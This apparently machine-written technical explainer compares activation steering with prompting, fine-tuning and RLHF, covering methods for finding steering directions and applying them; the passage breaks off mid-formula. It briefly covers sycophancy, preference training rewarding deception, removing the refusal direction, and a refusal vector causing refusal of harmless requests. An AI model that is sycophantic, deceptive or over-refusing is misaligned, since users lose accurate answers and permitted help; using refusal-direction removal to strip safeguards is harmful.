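# Activation steering compared with prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF

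## What prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering each change

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers the model computes while it generates text. It does not change the prompt or the model's stored parameters. Researchers use it to study what happens inside language models and as an alternative to the two established ways of controlling them, writing instructions into the prompt and training the model further. Further training includes supervised fine-tuning, which uses example responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of which of two responses is better.

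### How a transformer turns a prompt into text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Before a transformer processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that each layer of the network reads, uses in a computation, and updates by adding the result (Li, Patel and colleagues, *Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023). Bau Lab, in its course notes on interpretability, credits the idea of the residual stream to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

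new vector = old vector + what the layer computes

Each layer first uses attention to move information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from a noun several words earlier. A multilayer perceptron then processes each token separately. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation, written h below. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each activation in the residual stream holds 1,600 numbers.

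After the last layer, the model converts the vector for the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the network again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every prompt. Activations are temporary values that the model computes from the weights and the text so far. Changing the prompt or the weights therefore changes the activations indirectly.

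### Three places to intervene

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, picture the model's possible behaviours as a landscape and each response as a path across it. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path partway along. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) has separate categories for methods that change how software picks tokens from the probabilities and for "soft prompts", trained vectors that take the place of words. For most comparisons, it is enough to distinguish methods by whether they change the input, weights or activations.

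Prompting changes the model's input. A developer writes instructions or places a few worked examples before the question, and the model adapts to the task with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The added tokens have their own activations, and attention carries information from them to later tokens. The developer controls the words but not the resulting activations. Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to phrasing and example order among the method's known weaknesses.

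Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's weights by continuing to train it to predict the next token, as in its original training, but on a chosen set of example responses. For each token in an example, the training algorithm calculates how small changes to the weights would affect that token's probability, then shifts the weights to make the token more probable. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory because it freezes the original weight matrices and trains only a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices.

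SFT needs someone to supply a good answer, but RLHF only needs someone to recognise the better of two. This makes RLHF useful for qualities such as tact, which people find easier to judge than to specify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe. The developer starts with a model that SFT has already taught to answer questions, collects several responses to each of many prompts, and asks people which they prefer. The developer then uses those comparisons to train a reward model, usually a further-trained copy of the same language model, which gives any piece of text a single score that is higher for the kind of response people preferred. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more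 likely. Because the human judgements affect the weights only through the reward model's score, which Lambert calls a proxy at best, the recipe also keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, omits the reward model. It uses the same kind of pairs, a preferred response and a rejected one, and adjusts the weights directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem more simply. Basic DPO uses a fixed collection of pairs, so the model does not generate and score new responses during training.

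Developers now use both methods as part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert illustrates the combined effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, completes it with "George W. Bush" and then continues with unrelated web text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, gives a two-sentence answer and stops.

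**The activations.** In the simplest form of steering, software intercepts the activation h at a chosen layer while the model is running and replaces it:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space that the developer has associated with some behaviour, and α is the steering strength. The later layers then process h′ as they would have processed h. Turner and colleagues compare steering vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a network adds at some point in its computation, and training normally sets its value. A developer can reverse the sign of α, change its size from one request to the next, or set it to zero, but all of these require access to the model's internals.

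Some methods edit a model's weights to produce a chosen change in its activations. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) includes a procedure that trains LoRA weights until the model's activations match the original activations plus a steering vector. The term "representation-based control" covers both these hybrids and activation steering itself.

### Why adding a vector might work

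Activation steering adds one fixed list of numbers to a network's internal state. The main reason to expect this to do anything except damage the network is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. A familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that early language models assigned to individual words. The difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", so adding a "male to female" vector to "king" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) extended the idea to neural networks in general, describing features of the input as "directions in activation space". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit that work with popularising the term, and counted two new papers using it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

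The hypothesis comes in several strengths, and people who cite it do not always say which they mean. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions, and it has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version says only that some features are directions, which is hard to refute. For steering, the relevant version is one that Lee and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Park and others, which makes three claims about a concept with two opposite values, such as male and female. The differences between matched pairs lie in a shared subspace; a linear classifier can measure the concept; and adding a vector can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives that last claim as an inequality. In the notation used here, for a positive α:

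P(concept | h + αv) > P(concept | h)

In the simplified model that these papers analyse, each candidate token y has a stored vector u(y). The token's score is the dot product h · u(y), where h is the activation at the very end of the network. The score grows as the two vectors line up. Adding αv to h changes the score by α(v · u(y)), which raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point broadly along v and lowers the scores of those whose vectors point the other way. Since probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores, adding αv multiplies the odds of token y against token z by exp(α v · (u(y) − u(z))). This factor does not depend on h, so the same vector changes the odds by the same ratio whatever the prompt was.

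But developers usually steer in the middle of the network, where many non-linear steps still separate v from the output. Lee and colleagues point out that the theoretical results apply only to the last layer, and that nobody has proved them for earlier layers. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to try steering at a middle layer, but developers have to test whether the direction works there.

Researchers disagree about how much steering depends on this hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats it as the foundation of the whole approach. Ostermann and colleagues think steering needs only approximately linear structure that is stable enough at some layer for an added vector to have a predictable effect. The weaker requirement seems right for practical purposes, because a developer who wants to change one behaviour does not need the model to represent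 every concept linearly. It also means that a successful steering vector is only modest evidence for the hypothesis in general.

### From image generators to language models

Adding a vector to change a network's output is older than large language models. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did arithmetic on the internal codes from which their network generated faces. Codes from single images gave unstable results, so they averaged three for each visual concept. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) used a method that steering researchers later adopted almost unchanged: take the average code of images with an attribute, subtract the average code of images without it, and add the difference to the code of a new face. It also reported that when attributes occur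 together in the data, such as being a man and having a moustache, the vector for one also contains the other. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, proposed corrections for bias of this kind, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) reproduces his "smile vector", which makes a single portrait look happier or sadder. For text, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte in Amazon product reviews. They found one unit, the "sentiment neuron", whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. When they held that unit at 1 or at −1, the network wrote positive or negative reviews.

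The first attempts to edit the activations of larger language models relied on repeated optimisation. Turner and colleagues cite a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to push activations towards a desired attribute, and work from 2022 that ran gradient descent for each new steering vector. In 2023 several groups replaced this optimisation with simple contrasts between examples. In June, Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along a "truthful" direction during generation. They had found that a classifier applied to a model's activations could often distinguish true answers from false ones even when the model wrote the false one. In August, Turner and colleagues published activation addition, which runs a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and uses the difference between the activations as the steering vector. They suspected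 that steering could produce behaviour that no prompt would. For example, a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might be capable of eloquent mathematics but never produce it, because its training text made that combination unlikely. In October, Zou and colleagues named the wider field representation engineering and divided it into reading (locating a concept in the activations) and control (changing it).

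### One request by three routes

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with users or flatter them instead of giving a correct answer.

To prompt the model, the developer adds a line to the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation, telling the model to explain its reasoning and not give way when a user disputes a correct answer. This changes the token sequence before generation starts. The line stays in the context, where it is available to attention as the model generates each new token. Deleting the line is enough to restore the original behavior in the next conversation.

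With training, the developer does the work before deployment. For SFT, the developer gathers conversations in which a user pushes back and the assistant politely holds its position, then trains the model on those replies. RLHF and DPO need comparisons in which people prefer the candid reply to the agreeable one, and these take some care to collect because people often like being agreed with. Li and colleagues raise the concern that preference training in general may make some form of deception the best strategy, because it rewards pleasing an annotator, and they cite earlier findings on sycophancy as an example. Each method produces a new set of weights, so the change applies to every conversation without a reminder in the prompt. To undo it, the developer restores a saved copy of the old weights or, with LoRA, detaches the small added matrices, provided nobody has merged them into the main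 ones.

To steer the model, the developer first runs it on pairs of sycophantic and candid replies, records the activations, and computes a vector v that points towards sycophancy. Zou and colleagues mention 2023 blog posts by Rimsky that applied this kind of contrast to sycophancy. The developer saves v in a small file. When a user writes in, the serving software subtracts a multiple of v from the activations at one layer, and repeats this for each token the model generates. The stored weights and the prompt don't change. Once the developer switches the subtraction off, a new conversation runs on the original model.

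If a developer turns off steering partway through a conversation, it can still affect later replies. The replies the model wrote under steering remain in the context, and the model processes them like any other text. Serving software also usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and those results still include the effects of steering. The developer has to clear both the replies and the stored results to fully restore the original behaviour.

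## How a steering direction is found

To make a model less sycophantic, a developer has to turn that aim into a vector, a list of numbers as long as one of the model's activations. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much training they need. They range from averaging some recorded activations to using a training algorithm, which runs the model repeatedly and adjusts the vector until the edited model tends to write the desired text.

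### Averages of contrasting examples

Difference-in-means (DiffMean) needs one set of texts that show a trait and another set that don't. The developer runs the model on both, records an activation from each text at the same layer, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean of h over the positive texts) − (mean of h over the negative texts)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three positive texts give (2,1), (4,1) and (3,4), whose mean is (3,2). Three negative texts give (1,1), (0,2) and (2,0), whose mean is (1,1). The steering vector is (3,2) − (1,1) = (2,1). Adding it with α = 1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one. Individual negative activations may not land on a positive one. For example, (0,2) moves to (2,3), which is not among the positive activations.

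Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues tested on Llama 2, is difference-in-means with closely matched texts. Each positive text is a multiple-choice question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour. The negative text repeats the question with the other letter. For sycophancy, the question might contain a user's opinion and offer a choice between agreeing and disagreeing. The developer reads the activation at the letter, subtracts within each pair, and averages over all n pairs:

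v = (1/n) Σ [h(question i, behaviour letter) − h(question i, other letter)]

Pairing the texts does not change the result. If we pair the six points above in the order listed, the differences are (1,0), (4,−1) and (1,4), and their average is again (2,1). The benefit comes from using each question once on each side, so that its topic and wording largely cancel. The letter of the answer that shows the behaviour has to vary between A and B across the pairs, or v would also contain the difference between the two letters. The 2015 work on faces had the same problem with moustaches, because a difference of means contains everything that differs systematically between the two sets.

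The vector v depends on which layer and which token the activations are read from. CAA can use the answer letter because that is where the two texts differ. With free-form answers, the developer has to choose between, say, the last token of the prompt and an average over the whole answer. There is no formula for choosing the layer either, so developers try several and keep the one that steers best. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tried four roughly evenly spaced depths in each model, and searched separately for the layer to read activations from and the layer to add the vector to.

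### Principal components and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling language models, applies PCA to the activations from the positive examples alone. It subtracts their mean from each activation and uses the direction of greatest variance as the steering vector. On the three positive points above, this gives (0,1), far from the DiffMean vector (2,1), because the positive points differ mostly in their second number and the calculation doesn't use the negatives. PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the vector, since (0,−1) fits the points equally well, so someone has to check which direction corresponds to the trait.

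A variant called linear artificial tomography, which Zou and colleagues used in their work on representation engineering, applies PCA to differences between activations. In the *AxBench* version, the developer splits the activations into random pairs, scales each difference to length one, and takes the first principal component. Taking differences removes anything that all the texts share, but the trait dominates the first component only if nothing else varies more. Pairing each positive text with a negative one makes this more likely. Ye and colleagues got the best results in their main comparison from PCA on differences of this kind.

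A probe needs a small amount of training. It is a linear classifier that estimates the probability that an activation comes from a positive text:

P(positive | h) = σ(w · h + c)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, w is a direction, and c is an offset. Training adjusts w and c to make the probabilities match the labels, and the developer can then use w as the steering vector. Without a penalty on large weights, long training on the six example points turns w towards (1,1). This direction separates the classes by the widest gap, because the two numbers in each activation add up to exactly 2 for every negative and to at least 3 for every positive. But adding a multiple of (1,1) to the average negative, (1,1), cannot produce the average positive, (3,2).

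The same six activations have now produced three different directions, and the one that classifies best is not the one that moves one average to the other. In real models, a direction can be far better at classifying than at steering. In *AxBench*, the probe detected concepts with an AUROC of 0.940. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Used as a steering vector, the same probe direction scored 0.098 out of 2.

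A probe is trained to separate two sets of activations, so it can rely on any consistent trace of the trait, including one that later layers don't use. In the simplified model of the last layer, an extreme case occurs when v has the same dot product with every token's stored vector u(y). Adding αv then shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, however well v separates the examples. DiffMean has no guarantee against this problem, because it is also computed without measuring the edit's effect on the model's output. Its advantage is that it reproduces the average displacement between the two sets, including parts that a classifier doesn't need.

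### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes much more computing power to train than a probe, but needs no labels, and a single SAE supplies directions for many concepts. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the features, directions that stay fixed after training. The SAE calculates new weights f₁ to fₘ for each activation. There are many more features than numbers in h, and training keeps the approximation close while forcing nearly all the weights to zero for any one token. Because only a few features contribute at a time, researchers hope that each will represent something recognisable. To steer with feature j, the developer sets v = dⱼ and adds it like any other steering vector. Ye and colleagues prefer this to the common procedure of raising one weight and replacing h with the whole reconstructed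 sum, because that procedure also introduces the SAE's approximation errors into the model.

The developer still has to find the right feature. They can search descriptions of the features that a language model has written based on the texts on which each feature is most active. If labelled examples are available, they can also measure how well each feature separates positive examples from negative ones and choose the best, as *AxBench* does in one of its SAE conditions. Ye and colleagues ran the model on a batch of source texts, kept the features that were active across the batch, and tried each one as a steering vector. They could do this for Gemma and Llama, which have public SAEs, but found no suitable SAE for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

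Selecting by description or by classification has the same weakness as a probe. Both methods select a feature based on when it is active, but its effect as a steering vector depends on what later layers do with dⱼ. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. If it holds up, developers could use those connections to shortlist features before testing them.

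### Single neurons

The model already contains a large collection of directions that nobody has to train. A multilayer perceptron, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. The output of the whole perceptron is a sum over its neurons:

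output = a₁(h)w₁ + a₂(h)w₂ + …

Each neuron i has a fixed output vector wᵢ and adds more or less of it depending on the context. A developer can steer with the same vector by adding a fixed multiple, αwᵢ, in every context. GPT-2-XL has 307,200 neurons, so it has as many candidate vectors.

Researchers mostly gave up on neurons as units of analysis because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the token "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about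 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A developer also has to check the sign of the direction, because the "John" neuron contributes to the output only when its activation is negative. It therefore adds −w, and steering with +w would push the model away from "John".

In November 2026, the same two researchers, both at Anthropic, tested neurons as tools for steering and detection in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each output vector contributes. The output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled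 examples. This is roughly the reverse of the probe's result in *AxBench*, and it fits the selection method, which took account of what each neuron writes to the residual stream.

Researchers still disagree about how well individual neurons can be interpreted. In an October 2026 essay described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI startup, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2-XL neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, they will struggle to guarantee a complete picture, because it may do something different in combination with other neurons. This is a serious problem for certifying that a model is safe. It matters less for steering, because the developer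 can add the vector and measure what happens, although a neuron's unknown functions could cause off-target effects.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

None of the methods so far adjusts a vector according to its effect on the model's output. Gradient descent does this directly. The developer freezes the model's weights, treats the numbers in v as the only trainable parameters, and uses nearly the same objective as supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x and an example response y that shows the trait, the supervised steering vector in *AxBench* minimises

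L(v) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; with h replaced by h + v)

Here yₜ is the response's t-th token. The method needs example responses that show the trait, but no negative ones.

In the simplified last-layer model, the gradient is easy to write down. A small training step moves v in the direction

u(y) − Σ_z P(z)u(z)

When v is added at the final layer, each update moves v along the stored vector of the correct token minus the average of all the tokens' stored vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each token. If the model already gives the correct token a probability near 1, the two almost cancel and v barely moves. When v is added at a middle layer, the gradient is calculated backwards through the later layers, so the update accounts for their effects. This training takes many passes through the model, whereas DiffMean needs only one pass per text.

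Nothing in this objective requires v to be useful for detecting the trait. Rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which *AxBench* introduced, trains one vector w to do both jobs. For the token at position i, it first calculates a detection score:

aᵢ = max(0, w · hᵢ)

It then takes the k largest scores in the text, averages them, and adds w multiplied by that average to the activations. The training objective has a steering part and a detection part:

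L(w) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens; edited activations) + λ Σ aᵢ, with the second sum over tokens outside the top k

The first term rewards a vector that makes the example text more likely. The second pushes the remaining detection scores towards zero, so that w responds to only a few relevant tokens. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The benchmark has 144 labelled training examples per concept, which is few for fine-tuning. A language model wrote them from a short description of the concept.

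Several of the same researchers introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS) later in 2025. It replaces single example responses with pairs, much as DPO does for weights. For each prompt x, the developer needs a response y⁺ that contains the concept and an ordinary response y⁻ that doesn't. The basic quantity is the margin between their average log-probabilities per token while the vector is in place:

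m = (1/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺ | x; steered) − (1/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻ | x; steered)

|y| is the number of tokens in a response, and dividing by it stops the method from favouring short responses. Training minimises −log σ(m), which falls as the margin m grows. A second term of the same form applies when the software removes the direction from the activations instead of adding it, and this term favours the ordinary response. Training therefore produces a single vector that can both introduce and suppress the concept. The published objective also gives y⁺ more weight when the unsteered model finds it much less likely than y⁻. The pairs are no harder to produce than the data for the supervised steering vector, because the unsteered model can write y⁻.

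Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that gradient-trained vectors steer better than differences of means and degrade text quality less. He also used gradient training to produce a single vector that steers for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. In a second experiment, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third one. Neither result fits the idea that adding more of a vector means adding more of one concept.

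One objection is that these vectors are artificial, whereas a difference of means or an SAE feature corresponds to something the model represents. Hewitt responds that he sees no reason to call an average of high-dimensional activations more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define naturalness precisely. The objection still has some merit, because he optimised his vectors to behave strangely, which proves that such vectors exist but is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. Because such vectors exist, developers need to test a trained vector at the exact strength, and in the exact combination with other vectors, that they plan to use.

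### Which activations to read

Any vector computed from examples depends on the choice of examples. In a 2026 demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights without training. Astra found that the small model often got stuck in loops, then wrote short synthetic texts with and without repetition and used them to compute a direction for looping. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering. They also found that a direction built from the short synthetic texts worked substantially better than one built from the small model's real outputs. This is plausibly because two short texts can differ in little besides repetition, while two full solutions to a problem differ in many ways.

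In July 2026, Ye and colleagues published a more systematic test. They kept the edit h′ = h + αv and the methods for computing v the same, and changed only the text and token position from which they collected activations. They used three instruction-tuned models and 20 targets. Eleven targets were ordinary things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were tones or styles, such as anger or heavy use of emoji. The other two were refusing to answer and giving readable nonsense. For each target, they computed vectors from 16 source prompts and tested them on 70 to 100 unrelated questions, such as "What supports creativity?" An answer succeeded only if it expressed the target and stayed readable, so "cat cat cat cat" was a failure. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched independent labels on 87% of a sample.

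The source texts contained an instruction to show the behaviour, an answer that showed it, or both. Activations were either taken from the last token or averaged over all tokens. The table gives success rates averaged over the methods used to compute v, which included DiffMean, PCA and, for Llama and Gemma, SAE features.

| Source text | Activation read | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
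|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Of the sources Ye and colleagues compared, the common method of averaging over answers that show the behaviour performed worst. The best source on average was a prompt with an instruction and a question but no example of the behaviour, with the activation read just before the model replied. They call this point the execution boundary. They then wrote prompts that stop just before the target. For dogs, the prompt might contain an instruction to write about dogs, three worked examples, and an unfinished answer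 ending "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activation at "my" goes into the vector. Prompts that combined an instruction with examples in this way were the best source for all three models.

The scores in the table are the best found across a grid of layers and strengths, so they overstate what a developer would get from settings chosen in advance. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons with settings chosen on one set of questions and tested on another. The combined source still beat averaged answers by 0.253 for Llama, 0.320 for Gemma and 0.414 for Qwen.

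Averaging over the prompt and answer together came close to the best result, but these results do not explain why answers work as a source. Ye and colleagues suggest that an answer in a given style contains many small boundaries, points where the model is about to write more in that style. Halfway through an angry reply, for example, the model is about to write more anger, and an average over the reply includes those moments. They tested this on 16 tasks in which the behaviour ends as soon as the answer appears, such as giving the antonym of a word. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that already contained it.

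They also tried removing the suspected ingredient. They took a direction u from boundary activations and subtracted from each answer-based vector the part that lies along it:

v_ablated = v − [(v · u)/(u · u)] u

In the two-number example, removing the part of (2,1) that lies along (0,1) leaves (2,0). For vectors averaged over prompt and answer, removing the part along the boundary direction cut the success rate from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. So the boundary direction accounts for a good part of these vectors' effect, but something else in them also steers the model.

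The position in the text from which a vector is taken seems to matter in its own right, at least for added vectors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The explicit instruction in the best sources may explain some of their success, since worked examples without one gave weaker results on the 20 behaviours. But the prompt-and-answer texts contain the same instruction, and their last token, which comes after the answer, scored only 0.248. The antonym-type tasks also worked with examples alone. The 2025 study of persona vectors, which covered a small set of character traits, reached a different conclusion about source texts, so the best choice may depend on the behaviour.

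A boundary activation also contains much that has nothing to do with the target, such as the topic of the last question and the format of the conversation. Ye and colleagues measured this by running the model on the end of each prompt alone, without the instruction or examples. The resulting activation was very similar to the full one in Gemma and Qwen, with cosine similarities of 0.77 and 0.82 (1 would mean the same direction), and less so in Llama, at 0.55. Their remedy, tail subtraction, is DiffMean with these shortened prompts as the negatives:

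v = mean of [h(full prompt) − h(end of the prompt alone)]

The remainder is the average change that the instruction and examples make to the activation. With ordinary contrasting prompts as negatives, simple averaging succeeded in 60% of cases for Gemma, 58% for Qwen and 35% for Llama. Tail subtraction did clearly better in all three models, at 86%, 73% and 55%. Ye and colleagues write that Gemma and Qwen gained most, as the similarity measurements would predict, but their own figures show that Llama gained more than Qwen. Their explanation for the size of the gains therefore needs more evidence.

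## How the direction is applied during generation

During generation, the serving software can add the steering vector to each activation, remove the part of the activation that lies along the vector, or hold that part at a chosen level. The worked examples in this section use the DiffMean vector from the previous section, v = (2,1), and the activation h = (1,3).

### Addition, removal and clamping

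Addition changes an activation h to h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. With v = (2, 1) and α = 0.5, the activation (1, 3) becomes (2, 3.5). Every activation gets the same shift, (1, 0.5), even if it already points strongly along v.

The other operations depend on how far h already extends along v. Dividing v by its length, √5, gives the unit vector v̂ ≈ (0.89, 0.45). The dot product h · v̂, about 2.24 here, is the projection of h on v.

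Removal, also known as directional ablation, subtracts the whole projection:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

This turns (1,3) into (−1,2), whose projection onto the direction is zero. The operation has no strength setting to choose. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2024 work by Arditi and others on the direction that controls refusal.

Clamping moves the projection to a chosen value τ, as in the 2017 experiment that held the sentiment neuron at 1 or −1. A one-sided version only acts when the projection is too low:

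h′ = h + max(τ − h · v̂, 0) v̂

With a minimum projection of τ = 3, the activation (1,3) falls short by 0.76, so the software adds 0.76v̂ and gets about (1.68, 3.34). The activation (3,2) has a projection of 3.58, so the software does not change it.

| Operation | Result for (1,3) | Result for (3,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, α = 0.5 | (2, 3.5) | (4, 2.5) |
| Removal | (−1, 2) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| Clamping to exactly 3 | (1.68, 3.34) | (2.48, 1.74) |
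| Minimum of 3 | (1.68, 3.34) | (3, 2) |

All four operations usually change the activation's length. Angular Steering, one of the comparison methods in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), preserves the length by rotating the activation within a two-dimensional plane. For example, rotating (1, 3) all the way onto the direction of v gives (2.83, 1.41).

### Which layer

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards conscientiousness one layer at a time. Steering early layers made almost no difference, steering layer 15 improved the result, and steering some other layers made it worse than no steering. A developer can test each of the 32 layers individually, but testing every set of three layers would require 4,960 tests.

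Several methods therefore try to predict good layers from the activations that the developer recorded to compute v. LayerNavigator, a 2025 method, scores each layer on how well it separates the positive and negative examples and how closely the differences within pairs align in direction. TopoSteer scores each layer on how spread out those differences are, and adds the vector at the layer with the highest score. To compute the score, it rescales the activations, treats each difference as a point, and finds the total length of the shortest set of links that joins all the points. Without the rescaling, the three differences in the earlier example, (1,0), (4,−1) and (1,4), need links of 3.16 and 4, so the score is 7.16.

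The unsteered Llama model gave the target answer an average probability of 77.6% across six personality-type behaviours. Steering a random layer raised this to 80.0%, LayerNavigator's choice raised it to 81.3%, and TopoSteer's raised it to 83.4%. The choice of layer hardly mattered for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, since every selection method scored between 85.6% and 85.9%, compared with 85.2% without steering.

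The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons when the software edited all the chosen layers at once. That count takes the better of two versions in each comparison. The standard version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one. These scores may help shorten a list of candidate layers, but a developer still needs to test those that remain.

### Which tokens

The software can edit the activations of the prompt, the response, or both, and it can stop partway. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes Prefix Steering, which uses a constant strength for the first k positions, counting from the last token of the prompt, and zero afterwards. The paper also describes schedules that reduce the strength linearly or exponentially. Even a short edit can affect the rest of the response after steering stops.

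Other methods reset the steering strength at each token. One compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without a trial edit, and steers weakly if the edit barely changes them. Another uses a probe and steers more strongly when the probe's score is low. A method can also learn a strength for each token from the effect of a prompt.

### How strong

A value of α means little by itself, because its effect depends on the length of v and the size of the activations. Activations vary considerably in size between layers and between model families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's own length:

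h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

The length ‖h‖ of h = (1, 3) is 3.16, so α = 0.5 now moves h by 1.58 along v̂, to (2.41, 3.71). In plain addition, the same α moved it by 1.12.

The simplified last-layer model shows why strength has an upper limit. The effect on the odds is exponential in α, so a vector that multiplies the odds of one token against another by about 2.7 at α = 1 multiplies them by about 22,000 at α = 10. At high enough α, the token that lines up best with v takes nearly all the probability, whatever the prompt was. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and isn't concentrated on a few tokens, then searching only below it.

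The best strength is often well below that limit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that most traits were most visible at low to moderate strengths and faded at higher ones, while coherence fell throughout. A minority of traits, mainly those involving formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

### Deciding whether to steer

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, give the example of a small Qwen model that, with a refusal vector added, declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses a second vector c, the condition vector, to decide whether to add v:

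h′ = h + f · αv, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

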